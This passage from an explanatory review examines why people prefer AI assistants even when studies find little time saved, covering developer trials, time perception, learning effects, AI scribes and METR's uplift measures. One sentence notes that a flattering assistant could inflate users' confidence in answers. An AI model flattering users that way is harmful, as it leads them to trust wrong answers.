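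Some developers may also have used AI more than they normally would because they were in a study about AI. By Newman's count, developers who said they were using AI as normal did 70 of the tasks, those who said they were experimenting did 119, and those who said they were using it as much as possible did 57. The first group lost less time than the others but did not save any.

METR paid participants $150 an hour, so they had no financial reason to hurry. They were paid the same way when working without AI, so this matters only if AI made it easier to work slowly. That is possible, given the extra idle time in the recordings.

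The developers' estimate could have been correct if AI led them to do more. A developer who used AI to add extra tests might rightly think that the same work would have taken 149 minutes without AI, even though they would then have written a simpler version in 100. Developers added 47 percent more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but line counts vary so widely that this could be chance (p = 0.16). AI also slowed the developers who said it had expanded their tasks less than those who said it had not, which is the opposite of what this objection predicts.

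METR's 2026 follow-up suggests that newer tools probably speed up developers like these, but METR still considers developers' own estimates of the speed-up quite unreliable.

### Effort as a cue to time

The trial showed that developers misjudged their time, but not why. Nate Rush, a co-author, told Davison the same in *Does AI really make coding faster?* The most popular proposal is that people judge how long a task took partly by how hard they worked, and that AI makes tasks seem shorter by making them easier.

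Research on time perception gives the idea some support. Liu and Wickens (1994) found that people's estimates of time depend partly on how mentally demanding a task is. Effort is a sensible cue in ordinary work, because harder tasks usually take longer. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), a study of programmers at the software company SAP, found that tasks with a higher perceived workload took more time. But effort would mislead people if AI made a task easier without reducing the time it took.

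Users can misjudge how much time AI saved them on short tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, had 836 people do tasks such as summarising an article or finding a spelling error, either alone or with GPT-4o. AI significantly reduced reported effort on 15 of the 24 tasks, but time on only three. Effort and time were only weakly correlated (0.26).

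Another 401 people forecast their times for the same tasks and expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds per task. Their forecasts for working alone differed from the measured times by less than three seconds on average, but people with AI took almost a minute longer than forecast. The forecasters expected a highly intelligent human helper to save only about 17 seconds, so they weren't just optimistic about any kind of help. Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time.

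Their experiment is consistent with that idea but doesn't test it directly, since the forecasters had not done the tasks and so had no feeling of effort that could mislead them. The same group's larger paper, *The efficiency-gain illusion*, makes the idea look too simple. Yu and colleagues again compared forecasts with results, this time for effort (on a seven-point scale) as well as time.

| | Forecast time | Actual time | Forecast effort | Actual effort |
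|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99 s | 94 s | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| With AI | 43 s | 86 s | 1.76 | 1.74 |

The forecasters overestimated the effort of working alone but got the time about right. For working with AI, they were right about the effort but expected the work to take half as long as it did. This suggests that they didn't work out time from effort, because a mistake about one should then have come with a mistake about the other.

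The researchers suggest instead that people misjudge the time because they lack a vivid picture of what working with AI involves. The timings fit this explanation. Writing prompts took 49 seconds on average, longer than people had forecast for the whole task, and reading and using the reply took another 38. Forecasters may have pictured the answer appearing and left out the work before and after it.

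A further experiment in the same paper comes closest to testing whether using AI distorts people's judgement. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to do two tasks with AI and others to do two alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks, with or without AI as they preferred, and rated how far they agreed that working alone was faster. Most participants correctly agreed that it was. But those who had started with AI agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and they chose AI for 44.5 percent of the later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent among those who had started alone. Using AI therefore made beliefs about time less accurate. It had no detectable effect on beliefs about effort, so there is no sign that those beliefs explain the greater use of AI.

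Evidence from ordinary work doesn't favour the effort explanation either. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) followed 22 SAP developers for four days. During development-heavy tasks, their sense of their own productivity depended on the quality of the AI's output, while the mental demand came from interacting with it. In METR's trial, one developer said working with AI felt like less effort, and another noticed no difference.

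### Waiting and remembered successes

People may also fail to count the time they spend waiting for an assistant, but this can explain very little of METR's result. If waiting took 4 percent of a 119-minute task, a developer who forgot all of it would remember 114 minutes, which is still more than 100. In the first of Yu and colleagues' experiments, the model took under three seconds to reply on average, so waiting can't account for an error of almost a minute.

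People tend to notice and dislike delays. *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of how response time affects how people judge AI answers, cites experiments in which longer page delays worsened users' performance and attitudes. Participants in the RealHumanEval study complained about a model that took 10 seconds. Waiting may feel different when an agent runs for several minutes and the user turns to something else. One of METR's developers spent such intervals on Twitter. None of these studies tested whether people leave out waiting time when they estimate how long a task took.

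The other proposal is that a developer may remember the afternoon when AI solved an unfamiliar problem at once and forget the many small corrections on other days. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) found that when people look back on an episode and judge how pleasant or unpleasant it was, they give little weight to how long it lasted, an effect they called duration neglect. However, someone can neglect duration in that judgement and still estimate it correctly when asked.

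Quentin Anthony, one of the trial's participants, described something similar. Davison quotes him calling language models "a big dopamine shortcut button" that people keep pressing because it might solve the whole problem. *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (The Decoder, 2025) reports his view that the models often seem so close to a solution that developers spend too long with them. Anthony was one of the four who were faster with AI, taking 38 percent less time. His remarks better explain why someone might persist with a failing tool than why they would later remember it as fast. Selective memory among users of AI assistants remains a conjecture, and METR's developers remembered some failures clearly, including the wasted hour.

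### When Copilot users guessed too low

Programmers in an early trial of GitHub Copilot appeared to underestimate how much time it saved them, which suggests that AI does not always make work feel faster than it is. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 professional programmers through a freelancing site and randomly gave some of them Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript that passed 12 automatic tests, which they could see. Participants earned between $20 and $160, with more for finishing sooner. The task was a small, self-contained new project, unlike the mature projects in METR's trial.

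Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a reduction of 55.8 percent. Afterwards, the Copilot users estimated their gain at 35 percent on average. If they meant 35 percent less time, they thought the task would have taken them about 109 minutes without Copilot, about 50 minutes less than the other group took. If they meant that they had worked 35 percent faster, they thought it would have taken only 96 minutes. These participants seem to have underestimated how long the task would take without AI, whereas METR's developers overestimated how long theirs would.

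The Copilot trial is weaker evidence of misjudgement than METR's. Its 95 percent interval for the reduction in completion time runs from 21 to 89 percent, so the participants' estimate of 35 percent could be about right. In METR's trial, the developers' estimate is far outside the interval. The Copilot averages also leave out everyone who didn't finish, and three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner Microsoft, which sell Copilot.

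Peng and colleagues also surveyed the control group, who had not used Copilot in the experiment. They showed these programmers a one-minute demonstration video and asked how much the tool would have helped. The average answer was 35 percent, the same as the estimate from programmers who had just used it.

This suggests that users may answer such questions mainly from what they already expected. METR's developers forecast a 24 percent saving and reported 20 percent afterwards, so weeks of experience barely changed their estimate. People who rely on expectations will overestimate a tool that does worse than its reputation and underestimate one that does better. This fits both trials without assuming that AI distorts the sense of time, and it also explains how the economists could be wrong in the same direction as the developers. However, neither trial tested the idea, and two matching averages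 of 35 percent could be a coincidence.

Peng and colleagues asked participants for the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about Copilot's release. Those who had used Copilot named $27.25 on average and the control group named $16.91, a statistically significant difference. Both groups gave the same estimate of the time Copilot would save, so beliefs about saved time can't explain why its users valued it more.

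## First explanation, continued: users mistake ease for understanding and correctness

A programmer who knows how long a task took can still be wrong about whether the code is correct, or about how much they learned while an assistant wrote it. Either mistake could make people like an assistant that doesn't help them. The usual explanation for both is that an assistant's answers are easy to read, and people take this ease as a sign that an answer is right or that they have understood it.

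### Processing fluency

Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take in information. When something is easy to read or comes to mind quickly, people are more likely to feel that they know it and to believe that it is true. Ease is often a reasonable guide, because people do find material easier when they understand it well. It misleads them when it comes from something else, such as good writing or having the answer in front of them.

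*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies this idea to AI tutors. It cites Koriat and Bjork (2005), who found that people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent, and Bjork and Bjork (2011), who showed that students confuse how easily they can recall something now with how well they have stored it in memory. A student who has just read a clear solution can recall it easily but may have forgotten it a few days later.

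Suppose a student has to work out when two approaching trains will meet. Working alone, she gets a negative time and finds that she subtracted the speeds when she should have added them. She corrects the answer and discovers a step she didn't understand. If a chatbot gives her the solution in five clear lines, she can see how each line follows from the one before, but she doesn't find out whether she could have chosen the next line herself. If the chatbot misread the question at the start, the other four lines will still read smoothly.

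*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes the same process in general terms. Instant, fluent answers reduce the signals of difficulty that normally prompt people to check their work, so people, especially novices, accept answers without verifying them. A flattering assistant could add to users' confidence, but that depends on how its developers trained it.

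The student could believe a wrong answer, or she could believe a right one and overestimate what she has learned from it. Researchers detect the first mistake by comparing her estimate of her score with her actual score while she has the assistant, but they have to test her without it to detect the second.

### A real gain and a larger imagined one

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested the first kind of mistake. They gave 246 Americans 20 multiple-choice reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) beside each problem. Participants had to send at least one prompt per problem. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had got right, how many they would have got right alone, and how many ChatGPT would have got right by itself. The researchers compared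 participants' scores with those of 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study.

| | Average score out of 20 | Participants' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 |
| Without AI | 9.45 (earlier study) | 11.61 |
| ChatGPT alone | 13.65 | 17.74 |
| Gain from using ChatGPT | 3.53 | 4.89 |

Participants overestimated their scores by about three and a half points, but they overestimated the gain from ChatGPT by less than one and a half points, because they also thought they would have done better alone than the earlier group did. ChatGPT did help, so anyone who preferred to have it for these problems would have been right, despite overestimating their own score.

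Doing the problems did not make participants more realistic. They expected to get 15.96 right beforehand and thought they had got slightly more afterwards. The developers in METR's study also kept roughly the same estimate after weeks of work. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the ratings averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher rating about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

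The table shows that participants overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four points and their own by nearly the same amount. They may have overestimated their own because they assumed that ChatGPT was usually right and that they therefore were too. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, although the correlation was weak (0.21). Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a press release about the research, warns that stopping at one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise.

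The people in the earlier study may have differed from these participants in other ways, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study with 452 people and its own group without AI. They paid participants for judging their scores accurately, and found the same pattern. But the size of the overestimate depends on the model. GPT-4o alone solved about two-thirds of the problems. With a model that solved nearly all of them, an estimate of 16 or 17 might be too low.

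### Errors that don't show

Some errors give the user no sign that anything is wrong. A login page with a security hole, for example, works normally when its author tries it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks, some with an assistant based on Codex and some without. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of how secure AI-written code is.

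Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied a similar problem with a much newer assistant, GitHub Copilot working as an agent and running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers, product managers and data scientists, 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They told participants in the instructions that the data did not record who had left.

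Without guidance, the agent would invent a rule for who counted as a leaver and then predict leavers from the same information the rule used. For example, it might label everyone who attends few meetings as a leaver and then find that low attendance predicts leaving. Such a model has an reported accuracy of 90 percent or more, but it has learned nothing about who actually leaves. Fifteen participants handed in a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. Two participants with data-science expertise noticed the circularity in their own model, and none of the novices did.

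Before the session, participants rated how much they trusted AI with this kind of work. Those who trusted it more were much more confident in their results afterwards (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI, but their work was no more valid or complete. So their confidence seems to have come largely from what they already thought of AI.

Expertise helped some participants notice problems but did not guarantee that they understood their work. Three of the eight experts couldn't answer any of the researchers' questions about what they had built. One of them had handed the whole job to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Two designers completed every required part of the task but scored zero for understanding. The participants who understood their work best had finished less of it, 30 percent on average compared with 76 percent for the others. These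 patterns should be tested in a larger study, since this one had only 20 participants, but they show why finished work is a poor guide to whether its author understands it.

### Assistants that make the user do more

If complete answers give people a false sense of understanding, an assistant that holds back part of the answer should produce better learning and more realistic confidence. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared four designs with 85 participants, mostly students, each of whom used only one:

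- The standard assistant gave a full answer at once.
- The explain-back assistant asked users to restate its answer in their own words and then corrected them.
- The contrasting assistant offered counterarguments and plausible wrong answers to think about.
- The guided-hints assistant led users towards the next step and gave the solution only if they pressed a button for it.

Participants used the assistant to learn an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered a question that a researcher marked.

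On the concept task, users of the standard assistant rated their understanding at 4.65 but scored only 1.90 out of 3, the lowest of the four groups. The explain-back group gave themselves the lowest rating, 4.32, and scored 2.36. However, the differences in score between the four groups were not statistically significant on this task (p = 0.16). The groups differed more clearly on the puzzle. The standard group again scored lowest, at 1.40 out of 4, and the guided-hints group did best, by more than one standard deviation. Only the guided-hints group scored significantly higher than the standard group after correction for multiple comparisons.

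The better results did not clearly require more effort. Average workload was between 1.93 and 2.38 for the concept and between 2.90 and 3.02 for the puzzle, with no significant difference between designs. The guided-hints group reported the lowest workload on the puzzle. Participants rated the contrasting assistant highest in the study for mental demand but lowest for frustration, so thinking hard did not necessarily frustrate people.

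Among users of the standard assistant, those who spent longer on the puzzle were much more frustrated (a correlation of 0.80). With guided hints, people who interacted more with the assistant were slightly less frustrated (−0.32). Eleftheriou and colleagues emphasize this reversal, but each group had only about 21 people, so the −0.32 correlation could easily be due to chance.

A rating of 4.65 out of 5 is not a prediction of a test score, so it doesn't show how far the standard group overestimated their understanding. The standard assistant also differed from the other three in giving longer answers and lacking their summary and quiz buttons. Since nobody worked without AI, the study cannot show that the standard assistant was worse than no assistant.

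Participants also rated how much they trusted the assistant and how good it was to use. Neither rating differed significantly between the designs, even though people learned less from the standard assistant. A company that relied on such ratings would have had little reason to replace it with guided hints.

### Good practice and worse tests

The best-known classroom evidence comes from *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study in which high-school students in Turkey had access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to a summary by Fernandes and colleagues, students with ChatGPT did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam than students who had never had it. Yet in surveys, the students who had used the unrestricted chatbot did not think they had learned less. A second version gave teacher-designed hints instead of direct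 solutions. Its users scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on later tests than users of the unrestricted version, according to a comparison in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

Other experiments have found a similar reversal between practice and testing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Students who judge their progress by how practice is going will therefore overestimate how much they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, participants also did better while using AI than they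 later did without it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens to working programmers. Shen and Tamkin ran the study through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They had 52 participants write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both programs on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

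The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and did not finish significantly faster on average. Everyone in that group completed both programs, while four people in the other group ran out of time. The quiz gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors while programming, compared with one for those with AI. Many of the errors in the group without AI could be fixed only by understanding how Trio works. This fits the idea that an assistant removes useful difficulties, although the study did not vary the number of errors directly.

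How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin sorted its users into six groups based on screen recordings.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
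| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the high scorers may already have been more motivated or more capable. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, which suggests that effort helps only when it goes into thinking about the code.

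Participants did not mistake all of this ease for learning. On average, those with AI reported less learning than those without it, and some described themselves in written comments as "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to the library. But they answered these questions after the quiz, which had just shown them what they didn't know. They may have felt more confident when their programs first ran.

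*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether 55 programming students remembered their own code. Of those who had worked without AI, 85 percent could accurately recall a line they had just submitted, compared with 48 percent of those who had used AI. Two days later, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others. But on one of the tasks, students without AI worked for nearly twice as long (11.4 minutes against 5.9), so some of the difference may come from spending more time with the code. Someone who only wanted a working program might accept remembering less of it in exchange for finishing sooner.

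### Learners who did not overestimate

Contractor and Reyes found almost the opposite of what the fluency explanation predicts. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on their computers. All the students then took a test without AI, and nearly all took another a week later.

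Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than those who could not, who averaged 56 percent. On a second test a week later, they scored 3.9 points higher, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Yet they rated their own knowledge no higher than the other students did. Some students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most about a fifth of the gain. No one broke the rules during the second test.

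After the second test, students estimated how AI had changed their score, or would have changed it.

| | Estimated effect of AI on own score |
|---|---|
| Students who could use AI | 3.0 points |
| Students who could not | 25.5 points |
| Measured effect | 3.9 points |

Here the people without access to AI greatly overestimated its effect. The AI group's average estimate was close to the actual effect, but individual students did not necessarily judge it well. About 30 percent of that group never used the ChatGPT account, and many students in the group estimated the effect at zero, which pulled the average down.

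The gain also varied with how students used AI. Most asked it to explain concepts, and they still tended to score higher a week later. About 9 percent of the AI users only had it do the work for them. Their first essays received much higher marks than those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better. These comparisons have the same weakness as those between Shen and Tamkin's groups, because students chose how to use AI.

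Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised experiments and also found a benefit, with an average learning gain from AI of 0.19 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average is weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots. Still, it rules out the simple view that learning with AI is usually an illusion.

A larger experiment found no sign that AI makes learners overconfident about what they can do alone. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right in a final test. Every group guessed too low on average, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI help. The differences between groups were not statistically significant.

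An assistant that raises accuracy could also make overconfident people better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matches how often they are right, without improving their judgement. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure of every answer, but only 20 percent of the answers are right. If an assistant raises that share to 65 percent and the person's confidence stays the same, the person becomes well calibrated but still can't tell which answers are wrong.

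### Whether users can check the answer

One likely reason these results differ is that some users could find out whether they were right. Fernandes and colleagues' participants never learned which of their answers were wrong. In Ma and colleagues' task, the most visible sign of quality was a high accuracy figure that the mistake had produced. In the early Copilot study, by contrast, participants could run their code and see it fail, and fewer than half felt more confident in Copilot's code, even though most preferred using it.

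A test without AI lets people check their own knowledge rather than the assistant's answer. Shen and Tamkin's participants had just taken such a test when they reported how much they had learned, and so had Contractor and Reyes's students when they estimated the effect of AI. But taking a test first can't be the whole explanation, because the learners in *Designing Against Deskilling* made their predictions before the final test and still did not guess too high.

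The question researchers ask may also affect how people judge themselves. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to estimate a score they had achieved with ChatGPT, and the estimates roughly followed their high opinion of ChatGPT. *Designing Against Deskilling* asked about a test that people would take without the assistant. Learners may be quite good at discounting the assistant's help when asked to, but not think to do so while their work is going well. The main counterexample is Bastani and colleagues' students, who did not notice that they had learned less.

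No experiment described here changed only whether users could check an answer, or only how smoothly it read, so both explanations remain plausible but unproven. Correcting the mistake also might not change what people prefer. Contractor and Reyes's AI group estimated the benefit at only three percentage points, but 88 percent of those who used AI called it helpful, and the group rated the task about 11 percent more enjoyable than the other students did.

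## Second explanation: users gain things the studies do not measure

In the invented example of the weekly report, Ana kept using an assistant that made the work less tiring, although it still took her an hour. If many real users are like her, their preference is not a mistake. People accept this reasoning about most other equipment. A programmer might buy a better chair because it is comfortable, without expecting to type faster.

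An assistant can also make it worthwhile for people to do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A trial that times people on a fixed list of tasks can't measure that gain.

Users do report such benefits. For example, participants in the early Copilot study said the tool gave them a starting point. But people can usually find a reason for liking something when asked, so stronger evidence has to come from comparing their workload or enjoyment with and without AI.

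### Doctors with AI scribes

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of clinical AI, with 2,885 health workers in total. Thirteen of the studies tested AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to check. All 21 measured workload or burnout with established questionnaires. The most common was the NASA Task Load Index, which people fill in after a task to rate such things as mental demand, effort and frustration. The table shows the combined results, mostly in standard deviations (SD).

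| Outcome | Average change | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1.29 SD lower | 0.42 to 2.16 lower | 2 |
| Time pressure | 1.46 SD lower | 0.11 to 2.81 lower | 2 |
| Mental demand | 1.29 SD lower | 3.64 lower to 1.07 higher | 2 |
| Work exhaustion | 0.35 points lower | 0.12 to 0.58 lower | 3 |
| Documentation time | 0.24 SD lower | 1.10 lower to 0.61 higher | 2 |

The evidence is too weak to establish that doctors felt much less strain without clearly saving time, although the figures for effort and documentation time initially suggest it. Those figures come from three studies that compared doctors before and after they got a scribe, with no control group. Only one study contributed to both figures, and in that study documentation time fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes.

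The figure for exhaustion is more reliable, because two of the three studies behind it were randomised trials. The larger trial, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to neither. After 12 weeks, doctors with either scribe reported a significantly lower task load, and their exhaustion was 0.27 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. One of the scribes cut documentation time by 9.5 percent. So doctors seem to have got some relief as well as a small time saving.

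Scribes may reduce clinicians' burnout by more than the time they save can explain. Researchers from several organisations, including the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 who did not. Rebecca Mishuris, the group's chief health information officer, said the modest reductions in documentation time were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

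Doctors can also get relief from a tool while misjudging how much time it saves them. In the pilot study *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes, according to software logs, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures don't cover quite the same people or hours, but the difference suggests that participants overestimated the savings somewhat. They also reported a lower workload from writing notes, though burnout did not change significantly.

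Other clinical AI has done less to reduce workload. In one study in the review, radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with detection software, compared with 15.7 without it, and did not report a lower workload. In another, a system that warns of sepsis in children raised the average workload score from 43 to 57. Gong and colleagues suggest that checking an AI's output can take more effort than the AI saves, although none of the studies measured that effort with an established questionnaire.

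### Mixed results among programmers

People often find short tasks easier or more pleasant with AI, as participants did in the experiments by Yu and colleagues and by Contractor and Reyes. Programmers have to check most of what an assistant gives them, and their results are less consistent.

In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 participants programmed with AI and 14 without. Those with AI reported less frustration (an average of 3.82 against 5.21) and less effort (3.63 against 4.14), but slightly more mental demand. Given the spread of the answers, the difference in frustration is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in effort could be. But the AI group also completed more of every subtask. Being stuck is frustrating, so the AI group was probably less frustrated partly because it got more done, which the researchers did measure.

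At SAP, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found that workload depended on how developers used Copilot. On assigned tasks, developers who used only its inline suggestions or only its chat reported less workload and finished faster than they did without Copilot. These advantages disappeared when they used both features on one task. In their everyday work, developers rated programming and related tasks as more mentally demanding with AI than without (4.72 against 4.14), and did not feel significantly more productive. They may have turned to AI for the harder tasks, so this does not show that AI added to the demand. They still called AI helpful in 88 percent of the cases where they used it.

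The same developers mostly agreed that AI made their work less strenuous. But 10 of the 22 disagreed that it made them feel more fulfilled, the highest number to disagree with any statement on the list.

All of these results rely on what people say about their own workload. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also measured reaction time, because people respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention. Twenty computer science students read six short Java programs, three of them with Google's Gemini chatbot, and answered questions about each program without the chatbot. Meanwhile, a small motor on each student's shoulder or arm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student pressed a button in response.

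Students took 11.2 percent longer to respond when they used Gemini, and they were still 6.9 percent slower while answering the questions, when they could no longer use it. The researchers excluded moments when students were typing, because typing would also have slowed their responses. Students understood the code about equally well with AI (3.22 out of 4) and without it (3.23), though many scores were so close to the maximum that AI could not have raised them much.

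Despite the paper's title, students did not report a significantly lower workload with AI. They worked harder without noticing and felt no clear relief that could justify preferring the assistant.

In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rate while students in Italy and Denmark programmed with and without AI. Brain activity suggested lower mental engagement with AI during the first task, and a higher blink rate suggested the same during the second. Neither sign appeared consistently across the tasks, and skin conductance and heart rate did not distinguish the two conditions.

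The two experiments' results may differ because writing a program with AI removes some of the work, while opening a chatbot beside finished code adds more to read. People also disengage when they are bored, so lower engagement does not necessarily mean relief.

### Satisfied without saving much time

*Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at the bank BNY Mellon about how satisfied they were with Copilot and how much time it saved them. Of the nearly 3,000 who responded, 86 percent were satisfied or very satisfied, although about 60 percent thought it saved them less than an hour a week. Nearly 400 were very satisfied though they reported saving no more than half an hour a week, while over 100 were neutral or dissatisfied though they reported saving more than two hours. The correlation between satisfaction and estimated time saved was 0.34, so estimated savings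 account for only about 12 percent of the variation in satisfaction.

The first explanation doesn't easily account for this. If a developer thinks Copilot saves 20 minutes a week, an imagined saving of several hours can't be why they are very satisfied with it. But 20 minutes is still worth having from a tool the employer provides, so these developers didn't need any further benefit to be satisfied.

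Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 of the bank's developers and managers, who described other benefits of Copilot. Several felt more self-sufficient because they no longer had to interrupt colleagues or search through websites. One, whose projects involved upgrading 30 to 40 software libraries, had stopped visiting Stack Overflow. Others described new frustrations, such as asking the same question four or five times to get a correct answer. Three valued having written the code themselves, which also makes it easier to find the fault when something breaks.

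### Three measures of uplift

People may also gain from AI by changing what they work on, so METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift, which it defined exactly in an analysis published in May 2026. Old tasks are those a person would do in a typical day without AI, and new tasks are those they choose once AI is available, even if they don't use it for all of them.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
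- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI, divided by its value without AI, when the person can choose their tasks in both cases.

METR's example is a software engineer who works eight hours a day on documents and pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but does not speed up documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of task, they now do four documents and eight pull requests.

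The old tasks take eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 33 percent (8 / 6). The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 50 percent (12 / 8).

The uplift in value lies between the two, provided that the engineer chooses well. With AI, the engineer could have filled the eight hours by doing a third more of everything on the old list. They chose the new list instead, so it must be worth at least a third more than the old one. Before AI, they could have fitted two-thirds of the new list into a day, but they preferred the old list. The old list must therefore be worth at least two-thirds of the new one, which means that the new list is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old. In general:

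uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Where the value falls in this range depends on how well one kind of work can replace the other. METR illustrates this by supposing that the value of a day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. The value of the engineer's day then rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41 percent. If instead every pull request needed its own document, extra pull requests would be useless without extra documents. The engineer would do a third more of both, and all three measures would be 33 percent.

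The range widens when AI has a larger effect. Suppose a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, and the value of a day follows the same square-root formula.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

In the fivefold case, a researcher who times a fixed list of old tasks will report a gain of 67 percent and miss nearly half of the gain in value. An engineer who estimates how long today's work would have taken by hand will report a gain of 200 percent, which is far too high. The difference between their answers would look like a preference-performance gap, although neither of them has misjudged how long anything takes.

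*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the ordering under two main conditions. People must choose the most valuable tasks that fit into a fixed amount of time, and doing twice as many of every task must double the total value. To choose well, people also need accurate beliefs about how much AI speeds up each task. METR acknowledges that people act on the uplift they perceive, and that this could reverse the ordering.

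The developers in METR's 2025 trial did not have such accurate beliefs. People who are similarly mistaken might move towards tasks that AI slows down, and so produce less of value. The ordering therefore can't show that users are right to prefer AI, because it holds only if they know what AI does for them.

A change in which tasks the developers did cannot explain their mistake either. They were estimating how much time AI had saved on tasks they had already listed, and METR says having AI did not seem to affect their choice of tasks.

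The analysis also leaves out strain, because it counts only the time a task takes. If an assistant makes every task easier but none faster, all three uplifts are zero. Cunningham and Whitfill do allow for leisure, so an engineer who finishes early and goes home has gained something. For someone like Ana, the only evidence comes from studies of workload and enjoyment.

### Cadillac tasks

The range is widest for work that hardly anyone would do without AI. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI makes it quick, and that adds much less value than one would expect from the time saved.

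Suppose a small app for personal use would take 40 hours to build by hand, and someone would build it only if it took three hours or less. With AI, it takes one hour. That saves 39 hours compared with building it by hand, but the person is only about two hours better off, because the app was worth no more than three hours of work to them.

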